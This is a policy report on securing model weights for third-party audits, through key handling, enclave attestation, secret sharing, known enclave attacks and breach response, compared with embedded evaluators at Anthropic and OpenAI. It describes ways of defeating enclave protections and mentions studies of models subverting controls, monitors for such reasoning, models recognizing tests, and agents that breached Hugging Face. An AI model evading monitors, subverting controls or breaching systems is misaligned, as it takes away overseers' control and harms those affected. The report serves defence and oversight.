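Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an intruder who takes over a developer's administrator account at a cloud company. The intruder finds the encrypted weights, identifies the key that protects them, and edits the access policy to allow decryption. The key never leaves its store, but the intruder still gets the model. Permission to edit the policy is therefore as dangerous as the key, and a custodian should require people from two organizations to approve any change to the policy.

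The cloud company's own key service is the most convenient place for the key, but the company would then be technically able to decrypt the weights it stores. ANSSI recommends a separate key provider for users who don't trust their cloud company. It warns that an outage at either company, or a break in the connection between them, would stop the whole system. That could be a serious problem for a hospital, but an audit can usually wait a day for repairs.

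#### Keys released only to an approved enclave

A custodian can also set its key store to release a key only to an enclave that proves it is running the approved program. The store checks the enclave's attestation report and encrypts the key so that only that enclave can read it, which means the custodian's staff never see the key.

This protection depends on the list of approved programs. If someone finds a flaw in an approved program and the custodian forgets to remove the flawed version from the list, an attacker can start that version, let it receive the key and then exploit the flaw. The store must also refuse enclaves that run with debugging tools turned on.

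In October 2025, ANSSI found that no available hardware security module could check attestation reports itself. Ordinary software therefore has to check the report and tell the module to release the key. An attacker who took over that software could get the key without a valid report, so the custodian should protect the software as carefully as the module.

The company that runs the enclave should not also vouch for it. *OpenPcc* (2026), a design for private AI services, requires this separation, but the double-blind pilot did not have it.

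#### Short-lived keys

The Cyber Safety Review Board suggests that cloud companies replace keys automatically and often, such as every month. A custodian could do better by creating a new key for each audit and destroying it when the audit ends. If a thief had copied the encrypted weights but not the key, the copy would then be useless unless someone later broke the encryption.

Some audits don't need a stored key. In the enclave procedure described earlier, the developer uploads its weights directly to the running enclave, whose temporary keys disappear when it shuts down. The custodian then has no encrypted file or key for anyone to steal between audits. Uploading 500 gigabytes takes about 67 minutes at one gigabit per second, so the developer could easily repeat the upload for each audit.

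The drawback is that the developer has to cooperate every time. A custodian that stored encrypted weights and could obtain the key without the developer could run a surprise audit, or finish one that the developer wanted to stop. Before accepting that extra risk, the parties should decide whether they need this much independence. They probably don't need it for the audit of test awareness, which runs once on an agreed date.

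If the custodian stores a key, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key store offline for especially risky models and connecting it only when an enclave needs to load the weights. The key might then be reachable for a few minutes per audit.

#### Splitting the key

The custodian can also divide a key among several holders so that no single theft reveals it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. His method is better than cutting the key into pieces, because each piece would reveal part of the key and losing one would make the key unusable.

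Suppose the key is the number 7, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The custodian picks a random number, say 4, and uses the line y = 7 + 4x. The three holders get the line's height at x = 1, 2 and 3, which is 11, 15 and 19. If holders 1 and 3 combine their shares, they find that the line rises by 8 over two steps, or 4 per step, so its height at x = 0 is 11 − 4 = 7. A thief with only the first share learns nothing, because lines through that point can have any height at x = 0. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that makes every possible key equally likely to someone with one share. To require three holders, the custodian uses a parabola, which two points are not enough to determine.

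Suppose each holder has a 2 percent chance of a compromise each year. If these are independent, the chance that at least two of the three holders fail in the same year is

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012

or about 0.12 percent. But the holders may share a weakness, such as the same software or the same contractor. A 0.5 percent chance of an event that compromises all of them would raise the total to about 0.6 percent, roughly five times as high.

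Adding holders does little to address the shared risk. If the custodian required three of five holders, the total risk would still be about 0.5 percent. Halving the shared risk to 0.25 percent would help more, lowering the total for three holders to about 0.37 percent. The holders should therefore use different software and suppliers before they recruit more members.

The calculation also assumes that a stolen share becomes useless at the end of the year. If the holders kept the same shares for ten years, each share would have an 18 percent chance of being stolen, and the chance that at least two were stolen would be 8.8 percent, even if the holders had no weakness in common. The holders can reduce this risk by changing their shares regularly without changing the key. In the example, they could add 5, 10 and 15 to their shares to get 16, 25 and 34, which still lie on a line that starts at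 7. A thief who combined the old share 11 with the new share 25 would get −3 instead of 7. With new shares every year, the ten-year risk falls to about 1.2 percent.

The parties must also agree on who gets the shares. If the developer, the custodian and a third organization had one each, no single party could block an audit. But the custodian and the third organization could decrypt the model without the developer's consent, which many developers would refuse. If the developer's share were always necessary, the developer could veto every audit.

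Splitting the key doesn't protect the weights while the model is running, because the enclave has to reassemble the key and decrypt the weights. If an enclave had a 1 percent chance of a break-in during the year's audits, the total risk would be at least 1 percent, however many people shared the key.

### Attacks on enclaves

Researchers have repeatedly broken the protections of enclave hardware since it appeared about ten years ago. Some attacks use only software, while others require physical access to the machine. In a software side-channel attack, a program outside the enclave infers secrets from effects of the work inside, such as timing or patterns of memory use.

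BadRAM, one of the attacks ANSSI cites, used cheap equipment to tamper with a memory module and bypass AMD's protections. AMD responded with a firmware update. In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published another attack, *TEE.fail*. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory, and recovered keys that Intel and AMD servers use for attestation. With such a key, an attacker can make an ordinary computer look like a genuine enclave. The team showed that the attack could also defeat the protections on NVIDIA's AI chips.

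Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to withstand such physical attacks. ANSSI had pointed out shortly before that chip makers explicitly exclude physical attacks from what they promise, although sellers often claim that enclaves are as secure as a customer's own machines. The agency concludes that enclaves can't protect data from a hostile administrator who carries out a targeted attack. Users who face that threat should choose a provider they trust or use dedicated machines in a place they control, with the enclave as an extra layer of defense.

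Gloria Z reached a similar view in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (June 2026). Cameras and locked cages deter a rogue employee in an ordinary data center, but a government that controlled the building could extract keys fairly easily. Anyone with the chip maker's signing keys could forge reports without a chip. Gloria Z considers it a bigger problem that outsiders can't inspect how companies design and manufacture the chips.

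These weaknesses make it important who hosts the enclave. If the developer hosts it, a physical attack by its staff doesn't put the weights at extra risk, because the developer already has them. But the developer could read the auditor's prompts, or forge a report for a model it never ran. If a cloud company or custodian hosts the enclave, the auditor is better protected from the developer, but the safety of the weights depends on the host's physical security and staff. For the audit of test awareness, the best compromise seems to be a dedicated machine in a locked room that both the developer and the auditor can inspect.

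The custodian can also limit the damage from stolen attestation keys. According to ANSSI, an attestation report can identify the individual chip as well as its model and software version. A custodian with a few dedicated machines could accept reports only from the chips in those machines, so a key extracted from a server elsewhere would be useless. This would not stop an attacker who had the chip maker's signing keys, but few attackers could get those.

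### Signs of a compromise

The use of a stolen decryption key is harder to detect than Storm-0558's use of a stolen Microsoft signing key. The group had to use the signing key on Microsoft's servers, so each forged login left a record that a customer could find. A thief with encrypted weights and a raw decryption key can decrypt the model on a private computer, where nobody else keeps a log. The custodian therefore has to detect the theft or the preparations for it.

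The key store's logs are the best place to look for misuse of the key. The audit of test awareness should need the key only once, so a second release would be a reason to stop all work. The custodian should also investigate any unplanned change to the access policy and any request from an unknown chip or an outdated program.

Copying the encrypted weights is easier to spot than copying the key, because the weights take up 500 gigabytes, while the key is so small that a limit on traffic would never catch it. At one gigabit per second, copying the weights would take little more than an hour, so an alarm that someone reads the next morning would be too late. The system should cut off any unexpected large transfer automatically.

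The custodian could also store a decoy, such as a worthless encrypted file with its own key. No honest person would have a reason to open it, so any attempt would be suspicious. The Cyber Safety Review Board suggests a similar measure for login systems, in which companies can put private markings in genuine passes to help them recognize forgeries.

The Board recommends keeping logs for as long as a key is in use and at least two years afterward, and perhaps ten years for the most important ones. Microsoft lacked the records to find out how it had lost its key. A custodian should store its logs where the people who manage the keys can't alter them, and give each developer the log for its own key at no extra charge. The State Department's discovery shows why customers should be able to look for problems that the holder has missed.

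### Responding to a theft

The custodian should first disconnect the key store and stop all audits, including those for other developers. It should copy the logs before shutting down any enclave, because the contents of the enclave's memory disappear when it stops. What to do next depends on what the thief took:

| What the thief took | What to do |
|---|---|
| One share of a split key | Give every holder a new share and destroy the old ones |
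| The encrypted weights | Destroy the key that opens them, and get a new copy from the developer under a new key |
| The whole key | Destroy every file that the key opens, and find out whether anyone copied one |
| Both, or the decrypted weights | Assume the thief can run the model, and warn the developer and public authorities |
| A chip's attestation key | Reject reports from that chip, and repeat the audits that relied on it |

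The custodian can repeat an audit, but nobody can reverse the theft of a decrypted model. After a theft, the developer can only prepare for misuse, for example by telling authorities about the model's dangerous abilities and helping others defend against them.

The proposed custodian agreement gives each party 24 hours to report a breach. The custodian should warn all its developers within that time, even if only one key seems to be missing, because it may not yet know how far the attacker got. It should also arrange in advance whom to call. Some of Storm-0558's victims ignored Microsoft's warnings because they looked like spam, and the FBI had to contact people again through its own offices.

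Early explanations are often wrong, so the custodian should say clearly what it doesn't know. In September 2023 Microsoft announced that the thieves had probably found the key in a file saved during a system crash. It soon realized it had no evidence that any such file contained the key, but took six months to correct the announcement. Meanwhile, its customers had reason to believe that it had found and fixed the problem.

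Before restarting, the custodian should find out how the thief got in. If it can't, it should assume the weakness still exists and replace the machines, software and keys that the thief could have reached. Developers should be free to withdraw their models until an outside security firm has checked the new system.

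## Placing evaluators inside the company instead

A developer can avoid setting up a custodian by inviting auditors, known in the field as embedded evaluators, into its offices. The weights stay where they are, nobody has to manage another key, and the auditors can question the staff. Anthropic and OpenAI both started programs like this in the autumn of 2026.

### Supervised rooms for health data

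Health researchers also sometimes travel to the data. The National Center for Health Statistics, the US agency that runs the main national health surveys, has a Research Data Center for files too detailed to release. A researcher submits a proposal listing the variables the study needs. The center's staff prepare a file with those variables and no names, and the researcher analyzes it on the center's computers in a supervised room. Staff check that the results don't identify anyone before the researcher can take them away.

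The agency has little to gain or lose from what a visitor discovers about asthma. Other researchers who doubt the result can apply for the same file and repeat the analysis. An AI company that hosts evaluators is also the subject of their study, and it decides whether a second team may check the first team's work.

### METR at Anthropic

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI systems. Its June 2026 evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 shows why evaluators wanted to work inside the company. METR (2026) tested the model through an API on 38 of its hardest software tasks, with a little extra information from Anthropic. The tasks were too easy to show the limit of what the model could do, and METR said a more confident assessment would take more time, more tests and more information from the developer.

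In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier company to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and compared these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started. The company said it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see this material and publish their conclusions. Six METR employees received company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require redactions.

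METR's first major result came on November 5. METR had investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and had done most of the work before the October announcement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff from August 12 to October 29, or roughly 28 weeks for one person, and included about fifteen interviews. METR also studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

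METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

The investigation also revealed a difference between the public and private versions of one document. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D"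 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

A custodian could not have found this, because the evidence was in a confidential report and in conversations with staff, and no query to a model would have produced it.

### What Anthropic removed

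METR's November assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), gives its conclusions but states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

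METR's earlier work with developers had lost less:

- For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models. Except where the report notes otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.
- For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR drew on its previous review, of a different Anthropic report about the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It had seen five passages missing from the public version of that report, and had received answers to more than two dozen questions.

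Deeper access may just give evaluators more secrets that they can't repeat. The subject also affects how much they can publish, because competitors want to know the causes of a developer's progress. An audit of whether a model recognizes tests would probably need less redaction.

A reader can still learn something from a redacted report. METR published its analysis of benchmark scores, which it estimated had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. But nobody outside can judge how METR weighed the redacted evidence, much of which METR says had several plausible interpretations.

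### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" on September 12. Ten days later the company published its principles for the work. It wanted assessors to test its safeguards with what it called grey box access and to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that the company is managing a risk adequately. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, notes that developers would have time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

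OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Its protocols cover the scope of each assessment, a secure on-site environment, disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and delays before publication.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by the nonprofit research lab Transluce, sets out the terms of a six-week project, starting in early December, to judge how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behavior. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve each team member. OpenAI also decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Disagreements go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI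 Foundation's board. Transluce can also go to the committee directly.

Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. The committee will receive the full report, but Transluce can publish results only about released models.

*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo Research staff would spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not request a removal just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

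### Who can see inside the models

An embedded team could in principle have deeper access to a model than any custodian would allow. The published terms mostly describe something else:

| Team | Subject | Stated access | Activations or weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | How much AI speeds up research | Internal tools, company data, interviews | Not disclosed |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models work covertly against their developers | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, some researchers | Not disclosed |
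| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training | "Model internals" | Activations, almost certainly; copies of weights not disclosed |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behavior in one large training run | Samples from checkpoints, training and test records, monitoring records | Not disclosed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, raw reasoning text, transcripts, safety documents | Neither is on the published list |

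A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through training. Access to a checkpoint may mean only that an evaluator can send prompts to that version of the model. OpenAI describes METR's access as "sampling" checkpoints, which suggests that METR saw outputs rather than weights.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, is the only team with a clearly stated route to the internals. It is also the least like an independent auditor, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve training. Goodfire will publish only some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. If Goodfire later had to judge whether the training run was safe, it would be judging a run it had helped debug.

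So the embedded programs don't yet replace a custodian. They have given evaluators access to the companies' records and some of their staff, but on the published terms, only Goodfire clearly has the access that the audit of test awareness needs.

### The arguments over embedding

The strongest argument for embedding evaluators is about timing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might also interfere with the training of its successor months before any release. Many risks depend on the AI company's practices as well as the model, such as whether its monitoring covers every use and how staff respond to an alarm.

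A custodian could deal with part of this by auditing checkpoints as well as the finished model, but it still could not tell whether staff had ignored an alarm.

Critics doubt that evaluators can be independent of a company that can remove them. Gyges (2026) answers no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks these ties would disqualify many of METR's staff if it were an accounting firm. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Bank supervisors, by contrast, have legal powers that a bank can't revoke.

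METR's record addresses some of this. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but said that Anthropic's evidence was not enough to show it. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. The November reports, which came out after Gyges wrote, were also uncomfortable for the company. But METR has not yet had to publish a finding that would force Anthropic to cancel a release, which would be a much harder test of the arrangement. METR doesn't depend on Anthropic's money, but it needs Anthropic's permission to repeat this kind of work.

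At OpenAI, the complaints are mostly about scope. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four teams seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule could discourage the employees with the most to report from contacting the team.

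Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. Korbak is in a dispute with OpenAI, but Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

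By early December one of the assessors, Apollo, was also complaining. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo considers the terms too narrow for a credible embedded evaluation. The public knows this only because Apollo had negotiated the right to describe its working conditions. That right seems worth including in every audit agreement, with or without a custodian.

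The restrictions also weaken the argument about timing. If the worst problems arise in models that a company uses only internally, an agreement that forbids publishing results about those models keeps the most important findings secret. OpenAI's board committee can act on them, but customers, regulators and other developers would not learn of them.

### Embedding and a custodian compared

The embedded column below describes existing programs. The custodian column describes a proposal, and some of the custodian's advantages could shrink once companies negotiated the terms.

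| | Embedded evaluators | Custodian |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of access | Deep for records, training and staff; mostly undisclosed for internals | Deep for internals, within approved programs; nothing about the company |
| Leakage risk | Evaluators may remember valuable ideas, and nobody can measure how much | The size and type of each release are known; the main dangers are a stolen key and combined results |
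| Independence | The developer chooses the evaluators and can end their access | An independent body approves requests, but the developer must still supply the model |
| Reproducibility | Poor: the work relies on interviews and private records | Good: the custodian can run the same program on the same weights again |
| Auditors served | Few: one team of six at Anthropic, four organizations at OpenAI | Potentially dozens a year |
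| What the public can check | The conclusions, the working conditions and the evidence that survives redaction | The method, the main result and a signed record of which model ran |

Embedding evaluators and using a custodian put different secrets at risk. An embedded evaluator who works on the company's machines may have no way to carry out 500 gigabytes of weights, but a useful training trick might fit into one sentence, which they could remember despite any limit on file sizes. METR now works inside two competing developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. An auditor who received only probe scores from a custodian would learn almost nothing about how the developer trained the model.

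Reproducibility gets less attention than access. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. If a second team interviewed fifteen other Anthropic employees, it might reach a different conclusion from METR's, and readers could not tell which team was right. A skeptic could ask a custodian to repeat the same probe on the same weights, and could then try new prompts.

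Each embedded team needs vetting, desks and hours of the staff's time, so companies will admit only a few and will tend to choose people they already know. A university group with one good idea for a probe is unlikely to be admitted, but it could send a program to a custodian.

### Choosing between them and combining them

A custodian suits questions that an auditor can write down in advance and answer with a number. Examples are the audit of test awareness and a test of whether fine-tuning restores a dangerous ability. A custodian is also better for comparing models from several developers, since it can run the same program on all of them. Embedded evaluators suit questions about what happened inside the company: what the training rewarded, how models behaved in internal use, and whether staff followed the safety case.

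Some investigations need both. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI covers four claims:

- *Training did not encourage subversion.* This needs training data, records of changes to the training, and people who can explain them, so Apollo has to be inside.
- *Strong tests do not elicit subversion.* A custodian could run these tests on any version of the model, and other auditors could repeat them.
- *Models have not attempted subversion in internal use.* The evidence is in the company's logs, which are full of confidential work. This also needs someone inside.
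- *Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion.* A custodian could test monitors and probes on prepared examples, but only an insider can check which monitors the company really uses.

The search for hidden objectives also needs both someone who can read the training data and a custodian. The first might notice that the data rewards flattery of one political party. The custodian could then test that suspicion on the model, and on the developer's other models, without giving anyone else the data.

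In the audit of test awareness, an embedded evaluator could check two things that a signed hash doesn't show: whether staff and customers use the file that the enclave ran, and whether the developer trained the model on similar prompts or against probes of this kind. Either kind of training could produce a low AUROC in a model that still recognizes tests.

The evaluator might also improve the prompts. Half of them are supposed to look like ordinary use, and the best examples are in the developer's private logs. The evaluator could select 10,000 suitable prompts from the logs and load them into the enclave without showing them to the outside auditor. The auditor would then have to write the test prompts from a description of the selected prompts' subjects, length and style.

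A custodian could make an embedded team's redacted findings easier to trust. If the team based a conclusion on a confidential table of benchmark scores, the developer could load the table into an enclave. A program approved by both sides could then calculate the growth rate and release only that figure. A second evaluator could check the calculation without seeing the table. The enclave would not show that the table was complete or genuine, but the embedded team could compare it with the company's own records. Findings based on interviews would still have to be taken on trust, because no program can verify what an employee said.

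The embedded evaluator and the custodian should be separate organizations. An evaluator that also approved the custodian's programs could favor its own requests over a competitor's, and its knowledge of the company would make any leak more damaging. Each organization should also be able to report publicly if the developer shuts out the other, because a company that hosts a friendly team of evaluators may otherwise say it doesn't need a custodian.
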